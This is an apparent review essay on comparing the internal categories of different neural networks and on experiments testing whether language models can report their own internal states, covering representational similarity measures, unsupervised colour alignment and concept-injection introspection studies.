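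Their example of a harmful change uses two binary variables, each in its own block. The change replaces x₁ with a variable that is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and leaves x₂ alone. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of x₂ into the new variable, so the operation no longer sets a block to a fixed value. The map from D₁ and D₂ to B₁ and B₂ mixes two variables in nearly the same way.

Unlike the linear rule, the theorem allows some non-linear changes to the coordinates and rules out some linear ones. In the counting network, the first two coordinates form the block for the count, and the third, m, is the block for the last symbol. We could bend or stretch the first two coordinates in complicated non-linear ways without changing what their block means. But if we add m to the first coordinate, a linear change, the block no longer determines the count. The states (1, 0, −1) and (−1,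 0, +1) then both have 0 in their first two coordinates, although one has count 0 and the other count 2.

The map from (g, n) to (g, n − g) also mixes the gender block with the number block. Someone who already knew that these blocks were separate could use the theorem as a reason to reject the map. But the theorem takes the blocks as given, and researchers search for alignment maps because they don't know the blocks.

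Its guarantee also concerns all abstractions together, so a change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose an abstraction records only whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and x₃ belongs to another block. Flipping both x₁ and x₂ whenever x₃ is 1 mixes the blocks, but x₁ and x₂ still differ in the same cases. In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between separately trained models and approximately preserved their effects.

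## Matching categories between systems with different inputs and bodies

To transfer an intervention from one network to another, as Zaghw and colleagues did, a researcher has to know which states of the two networks correspond. This is hard when the networks share no inputs or coordinates, and harder still when one system is a sighted person and the other is a program that reads text. Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether the relations among each system's own states are enough to match them, or whether matching also requires links to something outside both systems.

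### A state's place among other states

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in the 1980s that activation patterns have similar meanings if they are close together in a network's space of possible patterns. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called this view state-space semantics and attacked it in 1992. They objected that two people, or two networks, have different spaces, and nobody can compare positions in them without first showing that the dimensions of both spaces mean the same things. That requires already knowing when two things mean the same, which the theory was supposed to explain.

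In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) restate the objection for neural networks by asking how anyone can tell when two networks represent their inputs in the same way if they have different numbers of units and different connections.

By 1998, as Shea reports, Churchland had come to hold that a point's content depends on its position relative to the system's other contentful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the outside world. On this view, content doesn't depend on the dimensions of the space. Orange, for example, lies between red and yellow and far from blue, and this could be true in a space of three units or three hundred.

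### Correlating distances within each network

Laakso and Cottrell measure such relative positions by showing two networks the same m items and calculating the distance between every pair of activation patterns within each network. This gives each network a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and the similarity score is the correlation between the two lists. The method never compares activations across networks. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space leaves the score unchanged.

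They tested it on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were readings of each sample at different wavelengths of light. Laakso and Cottrell coded the inputs in four ways, which they compared to species with different senses:

- The "real" code gave 12 readings as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The binary code wrote the same readings as 96 binary digits.
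- The Gaussian code spread each reading over five units in a bell-shaped bump.
- The sequential code ignored the readings, numbered the samples from 1 to 627 and supplied the three digits. The samples were in order of colour, so the number carried some information about the category.

For each code, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights. Correlations between networks that used the same code were above 0.87. Correlations between networks that used different codes were above 0.8 for the real, binary and Gaussian codes, and somewhat lower when one of the networks used the sequential code.

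The high correlations between codes are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem, because most of the input codes were already similar. Distances between the real inputs correlated at nearly 1 with distances between the Gaussian inputs, and both correlated at about 0.6 with distances between the binary inputs. Only the sequential code was almost unrelated to the rest, so it provides the best test of whether networks with very different inputs converge.

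In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units and used only two input codes, a version of the real code with 61 readings and a version of the sequential code. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among networks with three to ten hidden units, the average correlation between those using the same code was 0.934 for each code. But the correlation between networks using different codes was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. Their evidence is therefore strong for networks of different sizes with the same inputs, but weak for networks with very different inputs.

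All the networks also learned the same five colour names. If two networks each place the five colours in tight, well-separated clusters, both will have small distances within a colour and large distances between colours. The correlation could then be high even if the networks arrange the shades within each colour quite differently. Shea cites work by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task arranged their states quite differently, so a shared task does not guarantee a similar arrangement.

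### Fodor and Lepore's reply

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, answer that the method compares neural spaces, where each dimension is the activity of one neuron, rather than semantic spaces, where each dimension is a property that the system attributes to things, such as the width of a nose. Showing that two brains are in similar neural states doesn't show that the states have similar meanings, so Churchland needs a further argument.

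In one of their examples, two people agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them also has views about how animate things are, and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The other person's space fits inside this larger one, and "rock" has the same position on the three shared dimensions, but the two concepts don't seem similar. The example is effective against Churchland's suggestion that a smaller space can be compared with part of a larger one. It is less effective against correlating distances, because the extra dimension would move rocks closer to animals and lower the correlation, though a researcher would notice this only if the test items included animals.

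Comparing distances between activation patterns does not measure the patterns' effects. Suppose a certain pattern in a small brain causes the animal to flee. If someone adds many neurons without changing the connections among the original ones, the same pattern may no longer make the animal flee, because its effects now depend on the new neurons too. Yet the distances between patterns in the original neurons could stay the same.

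Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning would be useful even if someone could measure it. We explain actions by supposing that a person's beliefs and desires are about the same thing. Someone who wants a diamond and believes that a certain shop sells diamonds has a reason to go there. A belief that the shop sells imitation diamonds is about something similar but doesn't provide the same reason. Shea replies that a measure of similarity still allows for identity, which would be a perfect score.

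Churchland also appeals to causal relations with the world to explain what a dimension means. But if a "redness" dimension gets its meaning from its causal links to red things, Fodor and Lepore ask why the concept of a dog couldn't get its meaning directly from links to dogs. The dog concept's position among other concepts would then not help determine its meaning.

### Differences in what systems know

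People also differ in their collateral information, meaning everything else they happen to believe about a thing. In Fodor and Lepore's example, one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. State-space semantics doesn't specify how many such differences two people can have before their concepts of Nebraska stop being similar.

In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, Calvo Garzón (2003) argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations cannot answer the collateral information challenge. The challenge arises because individuals may have entirely different histories. According to Shea, part of the objection is that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly arrange their states differently.

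The point about order is weak if similarity is enough. Laakso and Cottrell shuffled the order of the samples in their second experiment, and networks with the same code still had correlations of about 0.93. The point about different samples is stronger. Every network learned from the same collection of colours, so the simulations don't show what happens when one network has learned things that the other hasn't.

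Shea avoids much of the dispute by giving the arrangement of states a smaller role. In this account, clusters carry content, and a cluster's content depends on the properties its inputs share and the task the network performs, not on its distances to other clusters. Two networks can therefore have clusters with the same content in different arrangements. When networks have learned the same task from the same samples and their states form clusters, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is good evidence that they share categories, but a low score is not good evidence that they don't.

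### Eight pairings, then four, then one

The distances between a network's states may not determine how to match them with another network's states. For example, in the network that counts a's modulo 4, the first two coordinates place the four counts at the corners of a square, with neighbouring counts about 1.41 apart and opposite counts 2 apart. If two people each have such a network, in different coordinates, there are 24 ways to pair the four states of one with the four states of the other.

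| What the pairing must preserve | Pairings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| Distances | 8 |
| Distances and the effect of reading an "a" | 4 |
| Distances, the effect of an "a", and the answer | 1 |

A pairing preserves all six distances if opposite corners of the square stay opposite. Of the 24 possible pairings, four rotations and four reflections do this. The correlation between the two lists of distances is 1 for each of these eight pairings and −0.5 for each of the other 16. The correlation can therefore be 1 even when count 1 in one network is paired with count 3 in the other.

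Reading an "a" moves each count to the next. Reflections reverse this direction, so only the four rotations remain as possible pairings. The answer is "yes" at only one corner, so only one rotation matches the answers as well. Without the effect of an "a", the distances and the answer would leave two pairings, because counts 1 and 3 are mirror images.

Distances can also fail to reveal a match that exists. The second network in an earlier example takes tones as input and stores its count in four units, only one of which is active at a time. Any two of its states are the same distance apart, so the distances can't be used to choose among the 24 pairings. Laakso and Cottrell's score is undefined here because all the distances in one of the lists are equal. Yet the two networks' categories match perfectly, as the earlier comparison of their inputs and answers showed.

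Even a unique pairing doesn't determine what the states are about. Another network might use the same four points to track the seasons, moving to the next point at the end of each season and giving a signal only in winter. Every relation in the table would match, so only links to the outside world would distinguish this network from the one that counts letters.

### Translating with and without outside anchors

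The four counts are unusually symmetrical, and in most collections of concepts each item has its own pattern of distances. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, tested how well such patterns alone can identify matching concepts. Their program, ABSURDIST, receives only a table of distances for each system. It has one unit for every possible pairing, and the unit's activation, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the program favours that pairing. For two systems of n items each, the support for pairing item q with item x is

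R(q, x) = Σ S(D(q, r), D(x, y)) C(r, y) / (n − 1),

summed over all other items r in the first system and y in the second. D is the distance between two items of the same system. S is close to 1 when the two distances are similar and close to 0 when they are very different. C(r, y) is the current activation of the unit that pairs r with y. So q and x receive support if they have similar distances to items that the program already tends to pair with each other. Pairings that compete for the same item inhibit each other.

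Goldstone and Rogosky placed random points on a plane and made a noisy copy by moving each point slightly. With 0.3% noise, the program paired every point correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three points, 74% of those with five, and 92% of those with 15. Larger systems were easier to match because each point had more relations to other points that could identify it. Accuracy dropped sharply with more noise. At 0.6%, the success rate for 15 points fell to 17%, although random guessing would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts.

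They then gave the program an anchor, one correct pairing that it strongly favoured from the start. Without an anchor, the program correctly paired 31% of the items in 15-item systems with 0.6% noise. If the anchor had fixed only its own pairing, the figure would have risen to at most 35.6%. The actual improvement was much larger, because one correct pairing helps the program find others. In the counting network, an anchor for one count would reduce the eight pairings to two.

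In another test, the program could also compare the positions of items in the two systems directly. Internal relations alone gave better results than this external comparison alone, and combining the two worked best, even when the total weight was kept the same. The external comparison assumed that both systems measure the same properties, such as size and brightness. Systems with different senses may share no such properties, but they could still have an anchor, such as a shared word or an event that affects both.

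Goldstone and Rogosky claim only that the program finds corresponding concepts. They accept that two corresponding concepts may differ in content and that the program doesn't show what either one refers to.

### Convergence between vision and language models

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence was that similarity scores between vision models and language models rose with the models' capability. Supporters of natural latents would also expect this kind of convergence.

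Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the size of the models inflates many of these scores. One cause is width, the number of dimensions in each representation. Suppose two networks produce completely unrelated random activations for n items, in d₁ and d₂ dimensions. For standardised activations, the expected squared size of the table of covariances between them is

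d₁d₂ / (n − 1),

which is not zero. After normalisation, the score that unrelated networks of width d reach by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more opportunities for a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that each image goes with the wrong caption. They recalculate the highest score over all pairs of layers, repeat this many times, and find a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time. If the original score s is above the threshold and the maximum possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

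(s − τ) / (1 − τ).

Otherwise, it is zero. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes about 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with text. For each similarity measure, they then calculated the correlation between its scores and the language models' capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
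|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | How well one set of points fits the other after alignment | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest to each item | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in overall similarity largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. Chance agreement on neighbours is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, so here it is about 1% regardless of the models' width. Gröger and colleagues propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge on which items are near each other. They regard it as a weaker form of the Platonic one, because networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

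The bias from width is probably small in Laakso and Cottrell's results, since they compared networks with at most ten hidden units using hundreds of samples. The study by Gröger and colleagues had up to eight times as many dimensions as items.

### Which items are related, and how far apart

CKA compares numerical similarities across all items, while the neighbour measure records only which items are close. The two therefore differ both in scale and in whether they use exact values. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these differences by building a global measure that, like the neighbour measure, ignores exact distances.

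Another measure compares the two networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. For n items, each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of them that appear in both trees. After calibration, this score also tended to rise with the models' capability, so the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

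You and colleagues then required the networks to agree on distances as well. After putting the distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link the weight

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two networks, and τ (now a tolerance rather than a threshold) determines how much a difference between them reduces the link's weight. With τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one network as in the other keeps half its weight. With τ = 0.01, a 1% difference reduces the weight to 0.37.

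Scores have to fall as τ gets smaller, so the drop alone is not evidence that the networks disagree. The trend with capability also became flatter, both for neighbours and for the spanning tree, which is more informative. The same pattern appeared when You and colleagues compared models of video and text. As networks become more capable, they seem to agree more on which items are related, but their agreement on exactly how far apart those items are seems to grow much less.

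These results support shared categories only indirectly. Neighbourhoods overlap, so agreement about neighbours doesn't determine where one category ends and the next begins. All the comparisons also depend on anchors, which are pairs of texts and images that the researchers already know go together.

### Aligning colours without labels

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, removed these anchors. In their data, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness judged the similarity of pairs from a set of 93 colours. The researchers then asked two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to judge the same pairs. The models received each colour only as a HEX code, a short text code for amounts of red, green and blue light.

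Each group or model gives a table of dissimilarities. The method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for an assignment Γ between the colours in two tables that minimises

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l).

D and D′ are the two tables, and Γ(i, k) is the weight with which colour i in one table is assigned to colour k in the other. The sum is small if similar pairs of colours in one table are assigned to equally similar pairs in the other. The search can get stuck in poor solutions, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times and kept the solution with the smallest mismatch. They used the names of the colours only afterwards, to check how many colours had been assigned to themselves. Guessing would match about 1% of the colours correctly.

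| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation of dissimilarities | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Kawakita and colleagues included LAB and RGB, two standard ways of describing colours with three numbers, as simple baselines. LAB's correlation with human judgements was almost as high as GPT-4's, but hardly any of its colours matched. This confirms that a correlation can be high even when individual items match poorly. The correlations that Laakso and Cottrell found may have the same problem.

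However, an alignment can be nearly right and still have a low matching rate. If a method assigned every colour to its closest neighbour instead of to itself, the rate would be zero. GPT-3.5's mismatches were often between similar colours, while those for LAB were not.

The HEX codes alone don't explain GPT-4's high matching rate. A model that judged similarity by comparing the amounts of red, green and blue would behave like the RGB baseline, which matched about 5% of the colours. Kawakita and colleagues also showed patches of colour, instead of codes, to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The results were similar, though the matching rate was slightly lower.

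The study shows that GPT-4 can reproduce the structure of human colour judgements. It did not compare activations, so it leaves open whether GPT-4's internal states for the colours have the same structure. The models tested are also early ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### What shared human text contributes

GPT-4's judgements of how similar colours are to each other matched those of people with typical colour vision far better than the judgements of people with red-green colour blindness did. Yet colour-blind people have eyes and brains much like everyone else's, and GPT-4 judged the colours without seeing them. A match in similarity structure is therefore poor evidence that two systems have similar senses.

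One likely explanation for GPT-4's match is its training text, which was written mostly by people with typical colour vision. They name colours, compare them, explain which ones go together and list their HEX codes. A model could learn their judgements from this, much as a person who has never seen red can learn that it is closer to orange than to green. This would also explain why only 1.1% of GPT-4's colours matched when Kawakita and colleagues aligned it with the colour-blind participants.

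If so, the match is still real, and the text connects GPT-4 to colours through the people who saw them. But the match is weak evidence that a system with different senses would arrive at the same colour categories on its own. GPT-3.5 also learned from human text and matched only 11.8% of the colours, so learning from such text is not enough for a detailed match. The comparison can't show what made the difference, because the two models differ in many ways.

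The same question applies to the vision and language models. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to shared training data. Some of the vision models they tested, such as CLIP, learned from captioned images, so human language directly shaped their representations. Others, such as DINOv2 and MAE, learned from images without captions. Any agreement between these models and a language model can't come from shared text, but people still chose what to photograph. Laakso and Cottrell's small networks took no text as input, but they also learned five human colour names.

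A better test would remove the human contribution step by step. Researchers could train a language model on text that contains no comparisons of colours, or compare networks trained on sensor data that nobody had selected or labelled. If the match remained, structure in the world would be a better explanation for it. The problem is probably worse for words that describe inner states, because a person and a model have no equivalent of a colour sample that they can both examine.

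### Testing a match by moving states

In one useful sense, two networks have equivalent interpretations if the same simpler causal model explains how both work. One way to test this is to translate a state from one network into a state of the other, let the second network continue from there, and check whether it behaves as the first would have. Zaghw and colleagues used a similar test. Translating states is a more direct test than comparing the distances between them, because two networks can have the same arrangement of states but use it differently.

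We can run such a test on the two counting networks. After "aa", the first network is at count 2 and will next answer "yes" after two more a's. Under the correct pairing, we activate the unit for count 2 in the second network and play the tone that corresponds to an "a", and this network also answers "yes" after two tones. If the pairing is off by one step, we activate the unit for count 3, and the "yes" comes after one tone. A reflected pairing, which swaps counts 1 and 3, would pass the test when the first network is at count 2 but fail when it is at count 1.

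Like alignment maps, the translation between networks needs limits. Under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, unrestricted maps would make all networks that solve the same task count as equivalent. A translation should therefore also work on states from inputs unlike those used to fit it.

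## Whether a model can report categories of its own states

A person and a language model can't examine a sample of fear together, but the person can ask the model what it is thinking or how it feels, and current models readily answer. These answers are evidence of how the model's states divide into categories only if something connects its words to those states. Philosophers and psychologists first encountered this problem with people's reports of their own states.

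### How people learn words for inner states

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns. The sensation has no outward signs, so nobody else can tell when it occurs. The first entry gives one example of the sensation, but no rule for which later sensations are of the same kind. The diarist can check this only by whether the two seem alike, so whatever seems right will count as right. Wittgenstein concludes that "S" has no correct or incorrect use.

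The philosopher A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that every check ends with someone recognising something, even if only a word on a page, so if unaided recognition is never good enough, public checks fail too. A defender of Wittgenstein can answer that other people can test a public recognition independently, while the diarist has only more memories of the same kind.

Wittgenstein also considers what would happen if the diarist's blood pressure turned out to rise whenever the diarist wrote "S". The sign would then have a use, because the diarist could report a rise in blood pressure without an instrument. But it would no longer matter whether the diarist had recognised the sensation correctly, because the instrument reading would determine whether the report was correct.

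The psychologist B. F. Skinner asked how anyone could teach words for inner states in the first place. In *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms* (1945), he argues that a community teaches a word by rewarding correct uses, so it must be able to recognise them. With "red", parent and child see the same object, but with "pain", only the child feels anything. Skinner describes four ways around this:

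- The community can rely on a public cause, as when a parent sees a child fall and says "that hurts".
- It can rely on accompanying behaviour, such as crying or holding a jaw.
- Speakers can extend words from public things to private ones that resemble them, as with a "sharp" pain.
- People can learn words for their own visible behaviour and keep using them when the behaviour becomes too slight for others to see.

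All four are imprecise, so Skinner thought words for private events would never be as reliable as words for public ones. On his account, the categories also come largely from the community. "Toothache" covers whatever states tend to occur when people have bad teeth and hold their jaws, and these states need not have much else in common.

### What a language model lacks

A language model has no body, and it learned the word "afraid" by predicting human text, in which people usually write "I'm afraid" after describing a threat. A model can learn this pattern without having any state that plays the role of fear. Developers then train it further by rewarding some answers over others, which also affects how it describes itself. But they normally judge only the text and don't compare it with the model's activations.

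A model might still learn to report its own states by Skinner's third route. If it has learned to call a sentence strange, it might extend the word to a strange state of its own.

Unlike a parent with a child, researchers can also record a model's internal state while it answers, or put the model into a chosen state and then ask about it. This gives them the outside check that the diarist lacked, though, as with the blood pressure, the check itself defines what counts as correct.

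### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested several of Anthropic's Claude models using a method called concept injection. He added the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's internal state, then asked the model what it detected.

To get the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it answered. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". In the test, he told the model that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into its network on some trials. He added the pattern to one layer while the model read the question and answered it. The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

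A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that had already mentioned the concept could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The standard Claude models produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so their false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%.

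An injected pattern might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and the models did not say yes more often. A model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept. In another version of the experiment, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%.

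A model's ability to report its own states depends heavily on its training and on how the question is worded. Models trained only to predict text were no more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining injections, its answers suggested that it had noticed one in only 2 of 50 trials.

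Lindsey sets out four conditions for introspective awareness. The first three are that a report must be accurate, that it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that this influence must not pass through the model's own earlier words. The experiment is good evidence for these three on the successful trials. The fourth is that the model must internally represent that it is in the state, instead of just turning the state into words. Saying "love" because an injection makes the word more likely would not meet this condition. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for this condition is only indirect, and comes from the model having to answer yes or no before it names anything.

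### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. They counted detecting an injection separately from naming the concept.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | | about 20% (with detection) | 0 of 100 |
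| Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 1% to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32% | 1% to 13% | 0 of 50 |

The rates for Qwen and Llama leave out garbled and off-topic answers, so they aren't directly comparable with Claude's. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

When Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses were generally common, concrete and pleasant words with no apparent relation to the injected concept. If the models could partly read the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "butter" for "bread".

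A model may name the right concept because of the injection itself, since adding the pattern for bread makes the model more likely to say "bread". Two further experiments on Qwen support this explanation. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected injections about as often, but at the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. Wrong guesses also appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer. The models seem to detect something unusual and then guess what it is, with the injection gradually pushing the guess towards the right word.

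At many layers, the models may not even be detecting the injection. Lederman and Mahowald injected the pattern into the model that was answering, but asked it whether a different model had received an injection. At these layers, the models answered yes about as often as when asked about themselves. In a setting that avoided this problem, Qwen still answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt that it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both figures are below its detection rate for real injections in the same setting, so a tendency to agree explains part of the effect but probably not all.

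In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between a model's detection rates when asked about itself and when asked about another model as evidence of direct access. They have since lost confidence in that reading. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and the detection rate also fell when they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt. When the prompt about another model was short, a smaller gap often remained, so it is still unclear whether the models read their states directly or infer an injection from its effects.

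An injection can leave a trace inside a model even when the model fails to report it. In trials where the models denied detecting anything, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this effect.

### Ratings over a conversation

Injections are artificial, so these experiments provide little evidence about states that arise in ordinary use. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, compared a model's ratings of its own state with probe readings during conversations. They generated 40 ten-turn conversations between Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and a second model that played the user. After each turn, they asked the small model to rate separately, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was. They never showed it its earlier ratings.

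They also built a probe for each concept by having the model answer neutral questions under two opposite instructions, for example to sound happy or to sound sad, and taking the difference between the average activations. The probe reading measures how far a state lies in this direction. They took the reading from the model's previous answer, so that the question about happiness could not affect it.

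The ratings barely changed. Across the four concepts, the model used between one and four different numbers on average. Martorell and Bianchi therefore calculated an expected rating from the probabilities that the model assigned to the ten digits:

E = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9).

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, it answers "7" and the expected rating is 7.4. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, it still answers "7", but the expected rating falls to 7.1.

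The expected ratings rose with the probe readings. The rank correlation was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Random directions, the nearest equivalent of a false-alarm test, gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17. Adding a probe's direction to the model's state also moved the matching rating the way predicted for all four concepts.

In a larger model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were above 0.9 for wellbeing and interest, near zero for impulsivity, and −0.23 for focus. Martorell and Bianchi report that average agreement increases with model size, but they first removed two cases in which changing the state moved the rating the wrong way. One was impulsivity in the 8-billion-parameter model. Including it would lower that model's average from 0.61 to about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average would still increase with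 size, but less steeply.

A cheerful conversation could raise both the probe reading and the rating even if the model based its rating only on the text. Martorell and Bianchi point out that changing the state while keeping the text the same helps rule this out as the whole explanation. But this doesn't establish Lindsey's fourth condition, because adding a "happy" direction might make high numbers more likely in the same way that adding a "bread" direction makes the word "bread" more likely.

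### Activity tied to words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the words a model could say and look for the activity that would make it say them. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the state would affect the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. For a state h, the scores for all the words in the vocabulary are

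softmax(W norm(Jh)).

Here W is the matrix that turns the model's final state into a score for each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each token in the vocabulary thus gets its own direction in the layer. The averaging picks out what a state makes the model likely to say in general, not just in one text.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space part" for the part of a state that a sum of a few of these directions describes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this part often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, it contained "halfway" and "done" while the model counted to five. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning.

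In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues write that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. They also describe an experiment in which the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". It gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it wrote in Spanish.

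After this swap, the model's report was accurate about one part of its state and wrong about another. "The model represents the passage as Spanish" can therefore refer to at least two groupings of states, one that guides answers to questions and one that guides the choice of the next word. The two groupings normally coincide, so only an intervention reveals the difference. Even a perfectly reliable report would be evidence only about the grouping that guides answers.

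### Whether models can tell injections from strange text

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models in the injection experiments may detect only that something is odd. They added a condition in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it, but did not change its activations directly.

When Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B had to choose between "injected thought" and "nothing", they reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections. They also reported injections when only the text was strange, which proves little by itself because "injected thought" was the closest option they had. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Gemma mostly chose "nothing".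 Neither model reliably distinguished injected thoughts from manipulated text.

The experimenters separate injections from strange prompts, while the models seem to have at most one category that covers both. We would expect this if the models had extended a word like "unusual" from texts to their own states. A defender can reply that telling a model it is obsessed with bread also makes bread prominent in its internal state. The model might then correctly notice the same thing in both conditions without knowing the cause, as people can notice an intrusive thought without knowing where it came from. The results also come from open models and depend on the wording of the prompts, so the Claude models might do better.

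Singh and colleagues also examine experiments in which Ji-An and colleagues had a model read sentences about everyday behaviour, some describing wrongdoing. Ji-An and colleagues trained a probe to separate the sentences about wrongdoing from the rest, and labelled each sentence by its probe reading. The model saw some labelled sentences and then had to label new ones. It could have succeeded either by monitoring its own activations or by judging whether the behaviour was wrong.

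To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in activation space, but one unrelated to wrongdoing, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. A simple classifier given only the input embeddings did about as well as the models on labels derived from the main directions of variation in the activations.

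They conclude that a test must use labels that nobody could recover from the input alone. Taken literally, this is impossible in an ordinary run, because the text and the model's fixed parameters determine every state. The requirement therefore has to be that the labels are hard to recover. Injections are different because the researcher adds something that the text does not determine.

Singh and colleagues think even this is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. Every answer a model gives depends on its states, but nobody calls it introspection when a model judges whether a film review is positive. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's other processing. Macar and colleagues have found a circuit in Gemma-3-27B that detects anomalies, but Singh and colleagues think it may be part of ordinary processing.

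Lederman and Mahowald interpret similar evidence more favourably. They compare their results to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They regard noticing an anomaly and then inventing its content as a genuine, if limited, form of introspection. The dispute is therefore partly about what "introspection" means.

### Whose categories the reports confirm

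Even if a future model named every injected concept correctly and never raised a false alarm, this would not show that the boundaries between its states match the boundaries between our words. Similarly, someone can paint a mark at 20 degrees on a thermometer and read "warm" above it and "cool" below it. The reading is always correct and depends causally on the temperature. But nothing distinctive happens in the mercury at 20 degrees, and a mark at 19 would work equally well.

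In these experiments, the researchers chose the categories. Lindsey's patterns come from prompts that contain an English word, and Martorell and Bianchi's probes come from instructions to sound happy or sad. Each direction in the J-space corresponds to one vocabulary token, so the basic version of the J-space has no direction for a category that takes several tokens to express. A correct report shows that the model can use the human category. As with alignment maps, the choice of probe partly determines what a researcher finds.

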